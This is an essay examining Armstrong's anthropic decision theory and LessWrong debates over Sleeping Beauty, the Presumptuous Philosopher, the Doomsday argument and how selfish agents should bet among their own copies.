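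Armstrong also thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems. A credence of 1/2 might mean that one expects to be wrong half the time, but in Beauty's case that could be half of the wakings or half of the experiments. Dutch books don't settle the matter, since an agent's vulnerability to them depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Our intuitions may be no more reliable. Armstrong suggests that a sense of personal identity was useful to our ancestors because it kept them from jumping off heights in the belief that someone else would be hurt, but they never faced duplication or amnesia drugs.

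None of this proves that Beauty has no correct credence. It is a reason to see how far we can get without one.

### Three principles

Armstrong finds diachronic consistency, or consistency over time, the most intuitive principle. Under this principle, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. People do this by putting money in escrow or making public promises, and someone without these options can decide to be consistent. An agent whose preferences change predictably, and who can't commit herself, is easy to exploit, because a trader can sell her something today and buy it back for less tomorrow.

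Under this principle, Beauty on Sunday has control over both wakings, because she will remember Sunday at each. On Monday she has no control over the Tuesday waking, because she won't remember Monday then.

The incubator problem has no Sunday, so Armstrong adds a principle he calls irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, if identical agents face identical choices in two problems, with the same probabilities and the same consequences for their utilities, they should make the same decisions in both, however the problems arose. To see the appeal, suppose a second drug makes Beauty forget her whole life before Monday, though she keeps her preferences and still knows the rules of the experiment. Someone offers, for a fee, to restore those memories just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing she could remember would help her decide.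 But if the memories don't matter, it is hard to see why the existence of an earlier Beauty should matter.

The last principle, irrelevant inside details, covers two situations with the same setup and the same possible combinations of linked decisions. If each combination gives each agent the same utility in both situations, the agents should make the same decisions in both, even if they have those utilities for different reasons. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish agents. Diachronic consistency doesn't apply to them because their copies want different things, but he can compare a selfish agent with an unselfish one whose utilities match.

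Armstrong's earlier post *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011) used slightly different axioms, including one on which identical agents decide as if a single agent controlled all of them. A reader objected to the post's consistency axiom. He argued that Beauty has different information once she is awake, so it makes sense for her to choose differently. By his way of counting days, heads and tails are almost equally likely on Sunday, but tails is twice as likely as heads during the experiment.

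Another comment suggested repairing the axiom by applying consistency to rules. On Sunday, Beauty decides what to do given each thing she might learn, and her later selves follow that rule. This brings the axiom close to updateless choice and shows how much the axiom demands. An evidential thirder who wakes up will want to pay up to 4/5 for the coupon, although on Sunday she could see that paying more than 2/3 loses money on average. If she is consistent, she pays no more than 2/3, whatever her credence in tails has become.

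### What an unselfish Beauty pays

Suppose Beauty gives all her winnings to a cause she is devoted to, such as Anna's hospital. On Sunday, she can see that buying the coupon for £x at every waking would bring the hospital £(1 − 3x/2) on average. She therefore wants her later selves to buy below £2/3 and refuse above it, and by diachronic consistency they do. Without being a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, she reaches the same price as they would.

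Now suppose Beauty has to spend her winnings on herself before she goes back to sleep. If she adds up the welfare of her later selves, two of them gain 1 − x after tails, so the sum is the same as before and she again pays up to 2/3. She doesn't have to care about everyone for this. In Armstrong's example, she may want a chocolate bar for herself and not for Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind which Beauty gets it. (Someone who did care about everyone would also have to care about whoever sold her the coupon. He avoids this by having an unconscious machine sell it, and by supposing that the money is created or destroyed.)

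She might instead average the welfare of her later selves. After tails each of them gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the coupon is worth

½·(−x) + ½·(1 − x) = ½ − x

She now pays at most 1/2, like a causal halfer.

Armstrong reserves "non-indexical" for the Beauty with a cause, but all three Beauties are non-indexical in the sense of u(w, c) = U(w), because each gives every center in a world the same value. They differ only in how they calculate that value. In the standard problem, diachronic consistency is enough to derive all three prices. The incubator problem also requires the assumption that outside details are irrelevant, which lets us imagine an earlier Beauty who plans for the people the incubator creates. For the averaging agent, the average must exclude this imaginary planner, because including her would change the price.

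### How many people to average over

The price rises if Beauty averages over more people than her own wakings. Suppose there are n outsiders, who exist however the coin lands and never see a coupon. After heads, one person out of 1 + n loses x. After tails, two people out of 2 + n gain 1 − x each. The coupon is worth buying as long as

½·2(1 − x)/(2 + n) − ½·x/(1 + n) > 0

which gives a highest price of

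x = 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n)

| Outsiders in the average | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50p |
| 1 | 57p |
| 10 | 65p |
| 100 | 66p |
| Very many | just under 67p |

If there are no outsiders, tails doubles the population, so averaging everyone's utility cancels the effect of two people winning. If there are a million outsiders, one more Beauty hardly changes the population, so a Beauty who averages chooses much as she would if she added up everyone's utility instead.

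Armstrong points out that this resembles a well-known problem for the self-sampling assumption, which is that an agent's credences change with the size of her reference class. For the coupon, the match is exact. Put the n outsiders in Beauty's reference class. The chance that a random member turns out to be a waking Beauty is 1/(1 + n) after heads and 2/(2 + n) after tails. When she finds that she is one, her credence in tails should be

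[2/(2 + n)] / [1/(1 + n) + 2/(2 + n)] = 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n)

A causal decision theorist with this credence pays exactly what the averaging Beauty pays.

The arbitrary choice of a reference class has become an arbitrary choice of whom to include in an average. That seems like progress, because people differ in whom they care about, whereas it is hard to say what would make one reference class correct. But it is odd to want to average over outsiders. If Beauty averages over everyone alive, she needs to know how many people live in other galaxies before she can price a coupon on a coin toss, even though nothing she does will affect them.

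### Agents who are not identical

So far, each Beauty could count on the others to decide as she did because they were exactly alike. Armstrong wants a theory that also covers agents who are merely similar, or who have little in common except a willingness to cooperate. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both do the same thing" or "we will do opposite things". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true.

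In the laboratory game, each woman could either press a button that sent $30 to the other room or leave it alone and receive $10. If both women believe they will do the same thing, each expects $30 if she presses and $10 if she doesn't, so both press and their belief turns out to be true. If they believe they will do opposite things, each expects nothing if she presses and $40 if she doesn't, so neither presses and their belief turns out to be false.

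An agent who follows anthropic decision theory is willing to adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of worlds. If L is the linking, she chooses the joint decision d that maximizes

Σ P(w)·U(w, d)

among the joint decisions that L allows. For identical Beauties who want the same thing, this gives the prices already worked out. Armstrong doesn't say that rationality requires anyone to choose this way. He says that agents who do can make gains that others miss. A causal decision theorist misses them because she has in effect settled for another self-confirming linking, on which each agent decides as if the other's choice were independent of her own.

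His example of agents who differ uses the coupon again. Each Beauty is devoted to the same cause, but half of all Beauties, chosen at random, value a coupon at 5p more than it pays, perhaps because they like the color. Neither Beauty benefits from the other's liking it. If they believe they will decide alike, both will want to buy at 60p and both will refuse at 75p, whatever they think of the color, so the belief confirms itself at either price.

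At 68p, the cause loses an average of 2p if both Beauties buy. A Beauty who dislikes the color or doesn't notice it will therefore refuse. One who likes it will buy, because she gets an extra 5p from her own coupon. If their tastes differ, they act differently, and their belief that they would decide alike is false. Without that belief, each has to value her own coupon separately, at 50p or 55p, so both refuse and act alike after all. This problem arises at prices between 2/3 of a pound and 5p above that. Armstrong would like to solve it but doesn't say how.

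The theory leaves open a larger question, which is how agents should choose among linkings that divide a gain differently. Suppose the two women in the laboratory are now different people. They could agree that both press, for $30 each, or that the woman on the left always presses and the woman on the right presses half the time, which gives the left woman $15 on average and the right woman $35. Each would get only $10 if nobody pressed, so each has reason to accept either arrangement if the alternative is no arrangement. Both linkings are therefore self-confirming, but the women disagree about which is better.

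Armstrong acknowledges that this turns the decision into a negotiation, and that his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains. He sets the problem aside because identical Beauties can't gain at one another's expense by following the same strategy. It also isn't clear what agents should do when a linking is only likely to hold, or whether they should choose a linking before or after they learn their own preferences.

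### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher to make the self-indication assumption look absurd. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. Under the self-indication assumption, he is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe, so he is already practically certain that the second theory is right.

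As Armstrong notes, this works only if the larger universe also contains more presumptuous philosophers. If each universe had just one, the extra observers would make no difference, because the philosopher knows which observer he is. So suppose the smaller universe has one of him and the larger has N, where N is a trillion trillion. Every philosopher can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the universe is the larger one. If they add up each other's winnings, the coupon is worth

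½·N(1 − x) − ½·x

and their highest price is N/(N + 1), which means betting at odds of N to one. Even if the physicists' experiment made the smaller universe a billion times more likely, they would still bet on the larger one at a million billion to one.

Armstrong thinks these bets are no longer absurd once we understand the reason for them. The philosophers make them because a trillion trillion people collect if the universe is larger. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will accept terrible odds for a large enough prize. Many people find that troubling, but it is an old problem unrelated to self-location.

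We can check this explanation by changing the bet. Suppose a correct bet brings the philosophers a single prize of £1 to spend on a common project, however many of them there are, and an incorrect one costs the project £x. The stakes are then no larger in the larger universe, so the philosophers pay only 50p. Someone who was practically certain that the universe was large, and who thought his choice decided for everyone, would still pay nearly £1 for the coupon, so the altruistic philosopher isn't being presumptuous about physics.

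If the philosophers average each other's gains, or are selfish in Armstrong's sense here, they take the original bet only at even odds. He suspects that this is why the philosopher seems so much sillier than a thirder, since we tend to imagine Beauty's wakings as sharing their winnings and each philosopher as looking after himself. If the universe contained both altruistic and selfish philosophers, the altruists couldn't count on the selfish ones to make the same decision, because a linking between them wouldn't be self-confirming.

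Replacing N with infinity is harder. The self-indication assumption fails when the expected number of observers is infinite, but Armstrong says his theory still works if utilities are bounded. However, an agent who adds up everybody's welfare doesn't have bounded utilities. When a reader raised this in the discussion of *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems*, Armstrong replied that he didn't know how to deal with infinite ethics.

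### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption to the human race. If I am a random member of all the humans who will ever live, I am more likely to be this early in history if there won't be many more of us. So I should think extinction is closer than the ordinary evidence suggests.

Armstrong looks for a decision that would express this fear. Let X be an event that has probability p and ensures humanity's survival. If X happens, the total number of humans will be Ω. Otherwise it will be a smaller number, ω. Let Y be an unrelated event that also has probability p. An agent can choose one of two free coupons, one that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

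Someone who averages welfare over all humans divides the £1 by the size of the population. The coupon on X pays only when the population is large, so it is worth p/Ω. The coupon on Y pays in either case, and is worth

p·[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

Suppose p is 1/2 and survival would make the population ten times larger. The coupon on survival is then worth 0.05/ω, and the coupon on the unrelated event is worth 0.275/ω, five and a half times as much. Someone who adds up welfare values each coupon at 50 pence.

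An observer who didn't know about the averaging might conclude that the agent expected humanity to die out. In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong calculates what probability of survival the observer would infer, by comparing the survival coupon with a certain reward:

p′ = (p/Ω) / [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

With the same numbers, p′ is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The agent thinks survival has a probability of 1/2 but bets as if it were 1/11. Self-sampling would also give her a credence of 1/11 if she started at 1/2 and then learned that she was among the first ω humans. Her bets on unrelated events still reveal a probability of 1/2.

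The observer would be wrong about the agent's beliefs. She chooses the coupon only because she values £1 less when more people exist, and she would choose the same one even if she were certain who and when she is. In *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory* (2015), Armstrong also says that anthropic reasoning adds nothing to the effect.

One reader asked whether we should still behave as if the risk of extinction were higher. Armstrong answered that a consistent average utilitarian should, but that someone who adds up welfare or serves a cause should not. The average utilitarian prefers prizes that arrive in small populations, but this doesn't settle whether she would spend more or less on preventing extinction. That depends on how well off she expects later people to be, since their lives also count toward the average.

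This account of the coupons seems convincing, but it is a less complete answer to the Doomsday argument. Someone worried by the argument wants to know whether humanity is likely to survive, and may not care about averages. Armstrong answers that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities imply. But he took those probabilities as given in his calculation, so it shows that we can explain doom-like behavior without a higher risk of doom, not that the self-sampling assumption is mistaken.

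### Does it assume evidential decision theory?

A causal decision theorist may object that the principle of irrelevant inside details treats linked decisions as a single unit from the start, when her own choice causes only one of them. Armstrong accepts that the principle seems to build in evidential reasoning. He defends it as a kind of deal that selfish agents would want everyone to follow, including their own future copies. This gives little answer to an agent who is already awake. She would like the others to keep the deal, but nothing she does now will make them do so, so she has a reason to break it herself.

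The complaint has less force against the prices for unselfish agents. Beauty's commitment on Sunday causes her decisions at both wakings, so a causal decision theorist can accept every step. The incubator is harder for her to accept, because nobody there made a commitment and she has to agree that this doesn't matter. But if she has a thirder's credences, she reaches Armstrong's recommended price of 2/3 in the incubator too, by the result that Cooper and colleagues build on. The essay *Anthropics* instead favors combining self-sampling, using the smallest possible reference class, with a form of evidential decision theory, because its author prefers evidential theories.

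Anthropic decision theory also recommends different choices from evidential decision theory. In Conitzer's case of the white and black rooms, an evidential Beauty buys tickets that guarantee her a loss, even though she could see on Sunday that buying them was a bad policy. If she wants only a large final balance, diachronic consistency requires her to refuse them.

### Credences for science and for expectation

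Armstrong has said that he submitted his paper to seven philosophy journals and that all of them rejected it. In the comments on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he attributes this partly to reviewers' commitment to treating these problems as questions about probability. Their view has some merit, because we want credences for more than placing bets.

One use of the self-sampling assumption, which lets me reason as if I were a random observer, is in testing theories of the universe. If the universe is big enough, somebody somewhere will get every possible reading on every instrument, if only by mistake. The fact that someone got a certain reading then doesn't count against any theory. But under the assumption, the fact that I got it is evidence for theories on which most observers get it. Bostrom mentions this need to connect cosmology with observation as a reason for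 accepting the assumption, in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001).

We can try to justify ordinary scientific conclusions by asking what observers should decide, without requiring them to estimate which observer they are. Suppose theories A and B are initially equally likely, and both describe universes with the same huge number of astronomers. If A is true, 99% of them get a certain reading. If B is true, 1% get it by mistake. All those who get the reading will accept the same theory, and they want as many of themselves as possible to be right. They should accept A, as ordinary scientific reasoning also recommends, because this makes 99 times as many people right if A is true as accepting B would if B is true.

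Now suppose they average only over the astronomers who got the reading. If they accept A, all of them are right if A is true and none are if B is true, and the reverse holds if they accept B, so the reading supports neither theory over the other. They could restore the odds of 99 to 1 by averaging over every astronomer in the universe, but it would be strange if the strength of the evidence for a theory depended on whose mistakes the astronomers cared about. Adlam, who thinks that no purely self-locating credence is rationally compelling, would question whether science should have relied on such credences at all.

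Another difficulty is where the ordinary probabilities come from. A fair coin supplies them in Sleeping Beauty, but in the discussion of *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, a reader asked what supplies them when someone wonders whether she is a Boltzmann brain. We could imagine an outside observer who sees how common such brains are, but to say what that observer would see, we have to assume a good deal about the universe. Armstrong replied that the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions need the same starting probabilities, so his theory is no worse off. That is a fair reply to supporters of those assumptions, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that we learn what the universe is like from our own experience, and so have no probabilities that are free of assumptions about where we are in it.

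Beauty can also have expectations with no money at stake. Suppose the coin is under a cup beside her bed and she is about to lift the cup. How surprised should she be to see heads? When the reader pressed him about Boltzmann brains, Armstrong answered such questions with another: "what do you need to know this for?" Beauty might say that she wants her expectations to be as accurate as possible. But, as with Briggs's scores, the answer then depends on whether she adds or averages her errors across wakings. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* concludes that accuracy can't settle the matter, since measuring it requires choosing between adding and averaging.

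*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes the opposite view, that principles such as self-indication are justified in their own right as rules for belief. On this view, a person has no reason to change her beliefs when she starts to care more about her copies or adopts a different decision theory. We surely treat other beliefs this way. If Beauty came to love her Tuesday self, we wouldn't expect her to change her estimate of the chance of rain.

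Armstrong later gave some ground. In *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, he withdraws his claim that these probabilities have no answer, and says instead that several clear questions have gone under one name. Suppose someone keeps creating universes, half of them small, with one copy of you, and half large, with nine. All the copies then watch a sequence of random bits. We can ask:

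- What share of your copies are in large universes? The answer is 9/10, as self-indication says.
- What share of the universes with a version of you in them are large? The answer is 1/2, as self-sampling says.
- What share of the universes containing someone with exactly your memories are large? This starts at 1/2, rises to about 2/3 after one bit and approaches 9/10 as the bits accumulate, because a large universe is more likely to contain someone who saw exactly what you saw.

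On this account, a decision theory determines which question matters for the choice. An agent who values average utility across copies needs to know what kind of universe she is in, while one who values total utility needs to know where most of the copies are. Sleeping Beauty can therefore accept several answers about the coin. If she insists that only one of them tells her how surprised to be, Armstrong's theory gives her no way to identify it. It is unclear whether this is a gap in the theory or a mistake in her question.

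### Values in place of credences

Armstrong may only have moved the dispute between halfers and thirders from whether the credence in heads is 1/2 or 1/3 to whether Beauty averages or adds utility across her awakenings. Without an independent way to determine which she does, "averaging" and "adding" would be little more than new names for the old credences.

We can find out whether she adds or averages across her wakings by offering her a choice between two gifts before the experiment. One gives £1 to the woman who wakes if the coin lands heads. The other gives her 60p at each waking if it lands tails, to spend that day. If she adds, the gifts are worth 50p and 60p to her, and she picks tails. If she averages, they are worth 50p and 30p, and she picks heads. She knows who she is and what day it is when she chooses, and she and her friends all agree that the coin is fair. We could put the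 same choice to a stranger who will never be copied. So people who add and people who average want different things, and a thirder and a halfer may well give the same answer.

The dispute over whether to add or average winnings across awakenings doesn't always need to be settled. A Beauty who adds and a Beauty who averages can pay different prices without either being mistaken. When the money goes to a hospital, there is no dispute, because the hospital's total determines the price, which is 2/3 for both halfers and thirders.

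In the discussion of *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems*, a reader raised a harder version of the objection. He considered a fair coin toss with one person existing after heads and two after tails, each wanting candy bars for themselves. If you are equally likely to be any of the three possible people, a bet that pays you one candy bar on tails is worth 2/3 of a candy bar. If you have a 1/2 chance of being the person after heads and a 1/4 chance of being each of the others, it is worth half a candy bar. He objected that Armstrong's theory treats these cases alike because the coin is fair in both, so it can't be maximizing the candy you should expect to get. He thought that words like "selfish" merely labeled ways of combining people's utilities, chosen to give a convenient result.

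Armstrong answered that the labels stand for real utility functions, and that the reader hadn't described two different cases. With the same coin and the same people, someone who assigns 1/3 to each is a thirder, and someone who assigns 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is a halfer. Any evidence that could make a person switch from one set of numbers to the other would have to be a fact about the world, and his theory would take it into account. When the reader suggested changing how long people stay awake in each world, Armstrong replied that if they can tell how long they have been awake, they are no longer exact copies, and if they can't, the case is Sleeping Beauty with more wakings.

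That reply works well for someone who wants candy for all her copies, since she can add up the total from outside. It is less satisfying for someone who wants the candy herself. Even after being told how much candy there will be and how many people will get it, she still wants to know how much she should expect to get.

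## Selfish agents among their own copies

A selfish agent wants the candy for herself, and each of her copies wants it for herself too. If two women each wish for "everything to me", their wishes match word for word, but they disagree about which world is better, because the woman on the left wants the researchers to give the candy to the left room and the woman on the right wants them to give it to the right room.

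Armstrong counts Beauty as selfish if she cares about no other version of herself, including one separated from her by a memory erasure. A selfish Beauty's preferences are harder to specify than an altruistic one's. She has to care about herself a moment from now, or she could hardly make decisions at all. Where that concern stops affects how much she will pay for a coupon.

### Two ways to be selfish

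Armstrong gives the copies names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, though they are otherwise identical. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist. Each can pay £X for a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and because they are exactly alike, they make the same choice. If they buy, the results have these values for Sleeping Beauty, depending on what she cares about:

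| World | Probability | Adds up welfare | Averages welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −X | −X | −X | −X |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −X | −X | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2X | 1 − X | 1 − X | 1 − X |

Snow White's values are the same with the names exchanged.

The two kinds of selfishness come from two theories of personal identity. If physical continuity makes someone the same person, Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular woman, and a world without that woman is worth 0 to her whatever anyone buys there. If psychological continuity does, a lone Snow White is as good as Sleeping Beauty, because their minds are identical. When both exist, Sleeping Beauty still cares only about herself. Armstrong uses the columns as his definitions and leaves the theories of identity aside.

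For the physically selfish Sleeping Beauty, buying is worth

¼·(−X) + ¼·0 + ½·(1 − X) = ½ − ¾X

so she pays up to 2/3 of a pound. For the psychologically selfish one, it is worth

¼·(−X) + ¼·(−X) + ½·(1 − X) = ½ − X

and she pays only up to 1/2.

The whole difference comes from the second row, the world where Snow White exists and Sleeping Beauty doesn't. If Sleeping Beauty gives Snow White's loss there a weight of k, between 0 and 1, the highest price she will pay is 2/(3 + k), which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as k rises from 0 to 1. At k = ½ it is about 57p.

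The physically selfish woman's choice doesn't depend on her valuing her own absence at exactly 0. If she valued the world without her at 50 whether or not anyone bought a coupon, the 50 would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. The value would matter if her choice could affect whether she existed.

In Nolan's cases, a clear-headed person's attitude to worlds where she doesn't exist made no difference to her ordinary choices. It does affect them here, because anthropic decision theory gives worlds their ordinary probabilities, even the worlds that her own existence rules out.

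The psychologically selfish column is identical to the column for averaging, so by the principle of irrelevant inside details, Armstrong expects the same choice from both agents. The physically selfish woman's expected utility is exactly half that of someone who adds up welfare, so both will pay the same maximum price. The halving matters when an agent has mixed motives. Someone who is half psychologically selfish and half concerned with total welfare will pay up to 60p. If we replace her concern for total welfare with physical selfishness, she will pay up to about 57p.

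Each attitude has an odd feature. The psychologically selfish woman cares about Snow White when Snow White is alone but not when Sleeping Beauty is there too, although Snow White is the same in both cases. The physically selfish woman ignores the losses of someone exactly like her because that woman has another name, even though she may not know which name is hers.

### Advice from a gnome

Before he thought that selfish agents could differ in this way, Armstrong argued in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011) that they should all pay up to 1/2. A selfish person who buys at price x loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails. The average over everyone who exists changes by the same amounts, so he concluded from an earlier version of the same principle that a selfish person should make the same choice as someone who cares about the average.

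A LessWrong user called Beluga argued for 2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Suppose a gnome sits in each of two cells. The incubator then tosses its coin. It puts one person in one of the cells if the coin lands heads, and one person in each cell if it lands tails. The gnomes know this but don't know which cell the incubator will use if the coin lands heads.

Before the toss, a gnome faces four equally likely possibilities, since it may be in either cell and the coin may land heads or tails. In one of them, the coin lands heads and the person appears in the other cell. If someone appears in the gnome's own cell, that possibility is eliminated, and two of the remaining three have tails. The gnome should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3. Halfers have no obvious reason to object, because the gnome would have existed however the coin landed and has learned something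 it could have failed to learn.

The gnome now takes on the goals of the selfish person in front of it. Buying the coupon is worth

⅓·(−x) + ⅔·(1 − x) = ⅔ − x

so the gnome recommends paying up to 2/3. Beluga sees no reason for the person to ignore this advice. They want the same thing, and the gnome doesn't know anything about the coin that the person doesn't.

The same reasoning seems to fail if the person wants to maximize everyone's total winnings. The gnome then values buying at ⅓·(−x) + ⅔·2(1 − x) and recommends paying up to 4/5, although a calculation made in advance shows that paying more than 2/3 loses money on average. Beluga's explanation is that a gnome can have unselfish goals before the toss. It then cares about the person in the other cell even if its own cell stays empty, and it should choose its advice with that possibility in mind. It can't care about a selfish person in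 advance in the same way, because there may never be one in its cell.

Another user, lackofcheese, made this more exact in the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* by writing down what each gnome values in every possible case. If people buy, a gnome's utilities are:

| What the gnome cares about | Heads, its cell occupied | Heads, its cell empty | Tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
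| Money in its own cell | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Everyone's money | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Everyone's money, but only if its cell is occupied | −x | 0 | 2(1 − x) | 4/5 |
| Money of the nearest person | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The probabilities of the three cases are again 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Advice to pay up to 4/5 is right for the gnome in the third row, but a person who cares about everyone's money, even in cases where she doesn't exist, shouldn't follow it, because her goals differ from that gnome's in the middle case. A selfish person's goals match those of the gnome in the first row in all three cases, so lackofcheese thought she should follow that gnome's advice and pay up to 2/3.

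The fourth row gives Armstrong's reply. If each gnome adopts the goals of the nearest person, a gnome in an empty cell cares about the person next door, and the recommended price falls to 1/2. His opponent answered that a selfish person is indifferent to worlds where he doesn't exist, but this gnome isn't, so its advice counts losses that the selfish person doesn't care about.

Armstrong also objected that adding agents to such a problem may change it. Another user agreed that it sometimes does, but said it doesn't if the people know they are people and the gnomes know they are gnomes. That seems right as long as the number of gnomes is fixed. If the coin also determined how many gnomes there were, each gnome would have the same problem as the person it was supposed to advise.

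Armstrong then proposed to "ditch the gnomes", since they contributed little. He had treated selfish and averaging agents as equivalent because they have the same utilities in every world where they exist, but the argument had shown that they can still assign different utilities to worlds where they don't exist.

### Which possible person is me?

Beluga then argued against his own conclusion on behalf of an egoist who pays only 1/2. If the coin had landed the other way, someone else might have been in this egoist's cell, and he sees no reason to identify with that person just because they would have had the same cell. He would pay in counterfactual mugging, where the person who gains from his payment and the person who loses both descend from one earlier self, but the incubator's possible people have no shared past. Beluga asked whether there might be two coherent kinds of egoist.

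In reply, lackofcheese pointed out that an egoist who doesn't know his cell still has to decide how to count the two people after tails, either of whom could be him. If he averages their winnings, he pays up to 1/2. But if the gnome tells him that he is in cell B, only one person after tails can be him, and he can rule out that heads put someone in cell C. Buying is then worth ¼·(−x) + ½·(1 − x), so he pays up to 2/3. He would also pay up to 2/3 if the gnome said cell C, although the payoffs don't depend on his cell.

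A psychologically selfish agent of the kind in Armstrong's table can avoid this change of mind. Even after learning that she is Sleeping Beauty, she can go on counting Snow White's loss in the world where only Snow White exists, so her price stays at 1/2. But she then turns down a coupon at 60p to prevent a loss in a world that she knows isn't the actual one.

Wei Dai had already raised a problem of this kind for Armstrong's 2011 view. He asked what a selfish person should pay for a ticket on heads if the incubator always uses Room 1 after heads and someone tells her she is in Room 1. Armstrong answered that the news changes her preferences as well as her information. Before hearing it, she would plan to pay up to 2/3 if she got this news, because after tails she had an even chance of being in the other room and not having to pay. Once she learns she is in Room 1, she cares only about the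 person in Room 1 and pays up to 1/2. Unless she sticks to her plan, a trader may be able to take money from her by dealing with her before and after she hears the news.

Dai replied with a case without any copies. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the last one the opposite. You hear "heads". It seems you should pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. But you would pay only up to 50p if you averaged over just the people who might be you, given what you have heard. Let the ticket's price be £x. If the coin landed heads, 99 people heard "heads" and each gains £(1 − x). If it landed tails, one person heard "heads" and loses £x. Neither average depends on the number of people. Dai thought such an agent would never learn from evidence in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen to somebody.

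Armstrong's first answer was to average over all 100 people, which does give 99p, but Dai objected that this isn't what a selfish agent cares about. The later definitions handle the case better. You are one of the 100 however the coin lands, so on either kind of selfishness you care about the same person in both worlds. That person hears "heads" 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails. Buying is therefore worth

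½·(99/100)·(1 − x) − ½·(1/100)·x

which is positive as long as x is below 99p.

By 2017, Armstrong had stopped looking for the one correct way to be selfish. He calls selfishness "not a stable concept" and would start with whom an agent cares about, then derive a useful notion of identity from that. This notion may differ between agents. He thinks people usually make the mistake of reasoning the other way, first deciding who counts as the same person and then inferring whom a selfish agent cares about.

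The dispute lasted so long because both kinds of selfishness recommend the same things in ordinary life, so everyday talk of selfish people never had to distinguish between them. But that doesn't make them equally good ways to extend the ordinary idea. Physical selfishness gives the same price before and after a woman learns her name, while psychological selfishness can do this only by counting the losses of someone she knows doesn't exist. Such values are consistent, but I doubt many people would call them selfish.

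### Taking £1 from a copy

Even a definite kind of selfishness may not survive copying. Here is a constructed example. Researchers copy Anna overnight, and in the morning each woman finds a button that gives her £1 and costs the other woman £3. Each woman's result depends on both choices:

| | Other woman refrains | Other woman takes |
|---|---|---|
| She refrains | £0 | −£3 |
| She takes | £1 | −£2 |

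Suppose that Anna is selfish but knows about the buttons the evening before. Both women will once have been Anna, and each will be £2 worse off if both take than if both refrain. So if she cares about both at all, she prefers both refraining to both taking, whether she adds or averages their winnings. She would want only one woman to take if she cared more than three times as much about that woman as about the other.

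In the morning, each woman cares only about herself. If she follows causal decision theory, she reasons that taking leaves her £1 better off whatever the other does. Both take, and both end up £2 down. They no longer want what Anna wanted, though neither has forgotten the plan or learned anything surprising.

Exact copies who treat their decisions as linked will refrain, however selfish they are, because each compares losing £2 if both press with £0 if neither does. This reasoning doesn't apply if only one of the rooms has a button. The woman who finds it has no matching decision to consider, so even under evidential decision theory she presses it and takes the £1. Anna would still have wanted her to refrain, because the other woman loses £3.

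Wei Dai gives a similar case in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* Someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy two units, but the chooser, also an egoist, will take the one unit for himself. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to modify himself beforehand into another kind of agent.

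Anna could become someone who counts both women's money equally. Pressing the button would then be worth £1 − £3, or −£2, to the woman who finds it, so she would leave it alone. Her preferences would be non-indexical, though she could still be indifferent to strangers. Armstrong similarly predicts that agents who can change their definition of selfishness will want to.

Anna has a reason to change only before she becomes one of the two women. The next morning, the woman with the button would lose £1 by giving up her selfishness and gain nothing she now wants. Someone who will only ever have one successor has no such reason, though Dai would add that she may still expect to face something like counterfactual mugging.

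Anna could also keep her values and sign a contract that evening under which any woman who presses the button pays a £2 fine. Pressing would then leave that woman £1 worse off, so she would refrain out of pure selfishness and nobody would pay the fine. Changing her values would be more useful than a contract if she couldn't foresee every situation in which her copies might conflict.

### Where selfishness might come from

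Dai's larger question is what a selfish agent is, and he describes three ways to design one. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, such as how much pleasure it feels. In the second, it has fixed preferences about the world, which include a detailed description of the individual it should favor. In the third, it starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one.

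The third design fits Anna's case. In the evening she cares about both women. When a sign lights up in the morning, the one who reads "left" stops caring about the one who reads "right", and vice versa. Agents of the first and third designs would want to change themselves if they could. Agents of the second design wouldn't, but Dai doubts that humans are like this, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

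An artificial agent of the third kind would protect its current values by freezing them. A human might think she should never have let her observations narrow her concern, and try to undo the change. But if she restored the values she had before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. Dai doesn't choose between freezing the values and undoing the change. He also considers keeping our present way of deciding, despite its inconsistencies, because we may value not becoming too alien.

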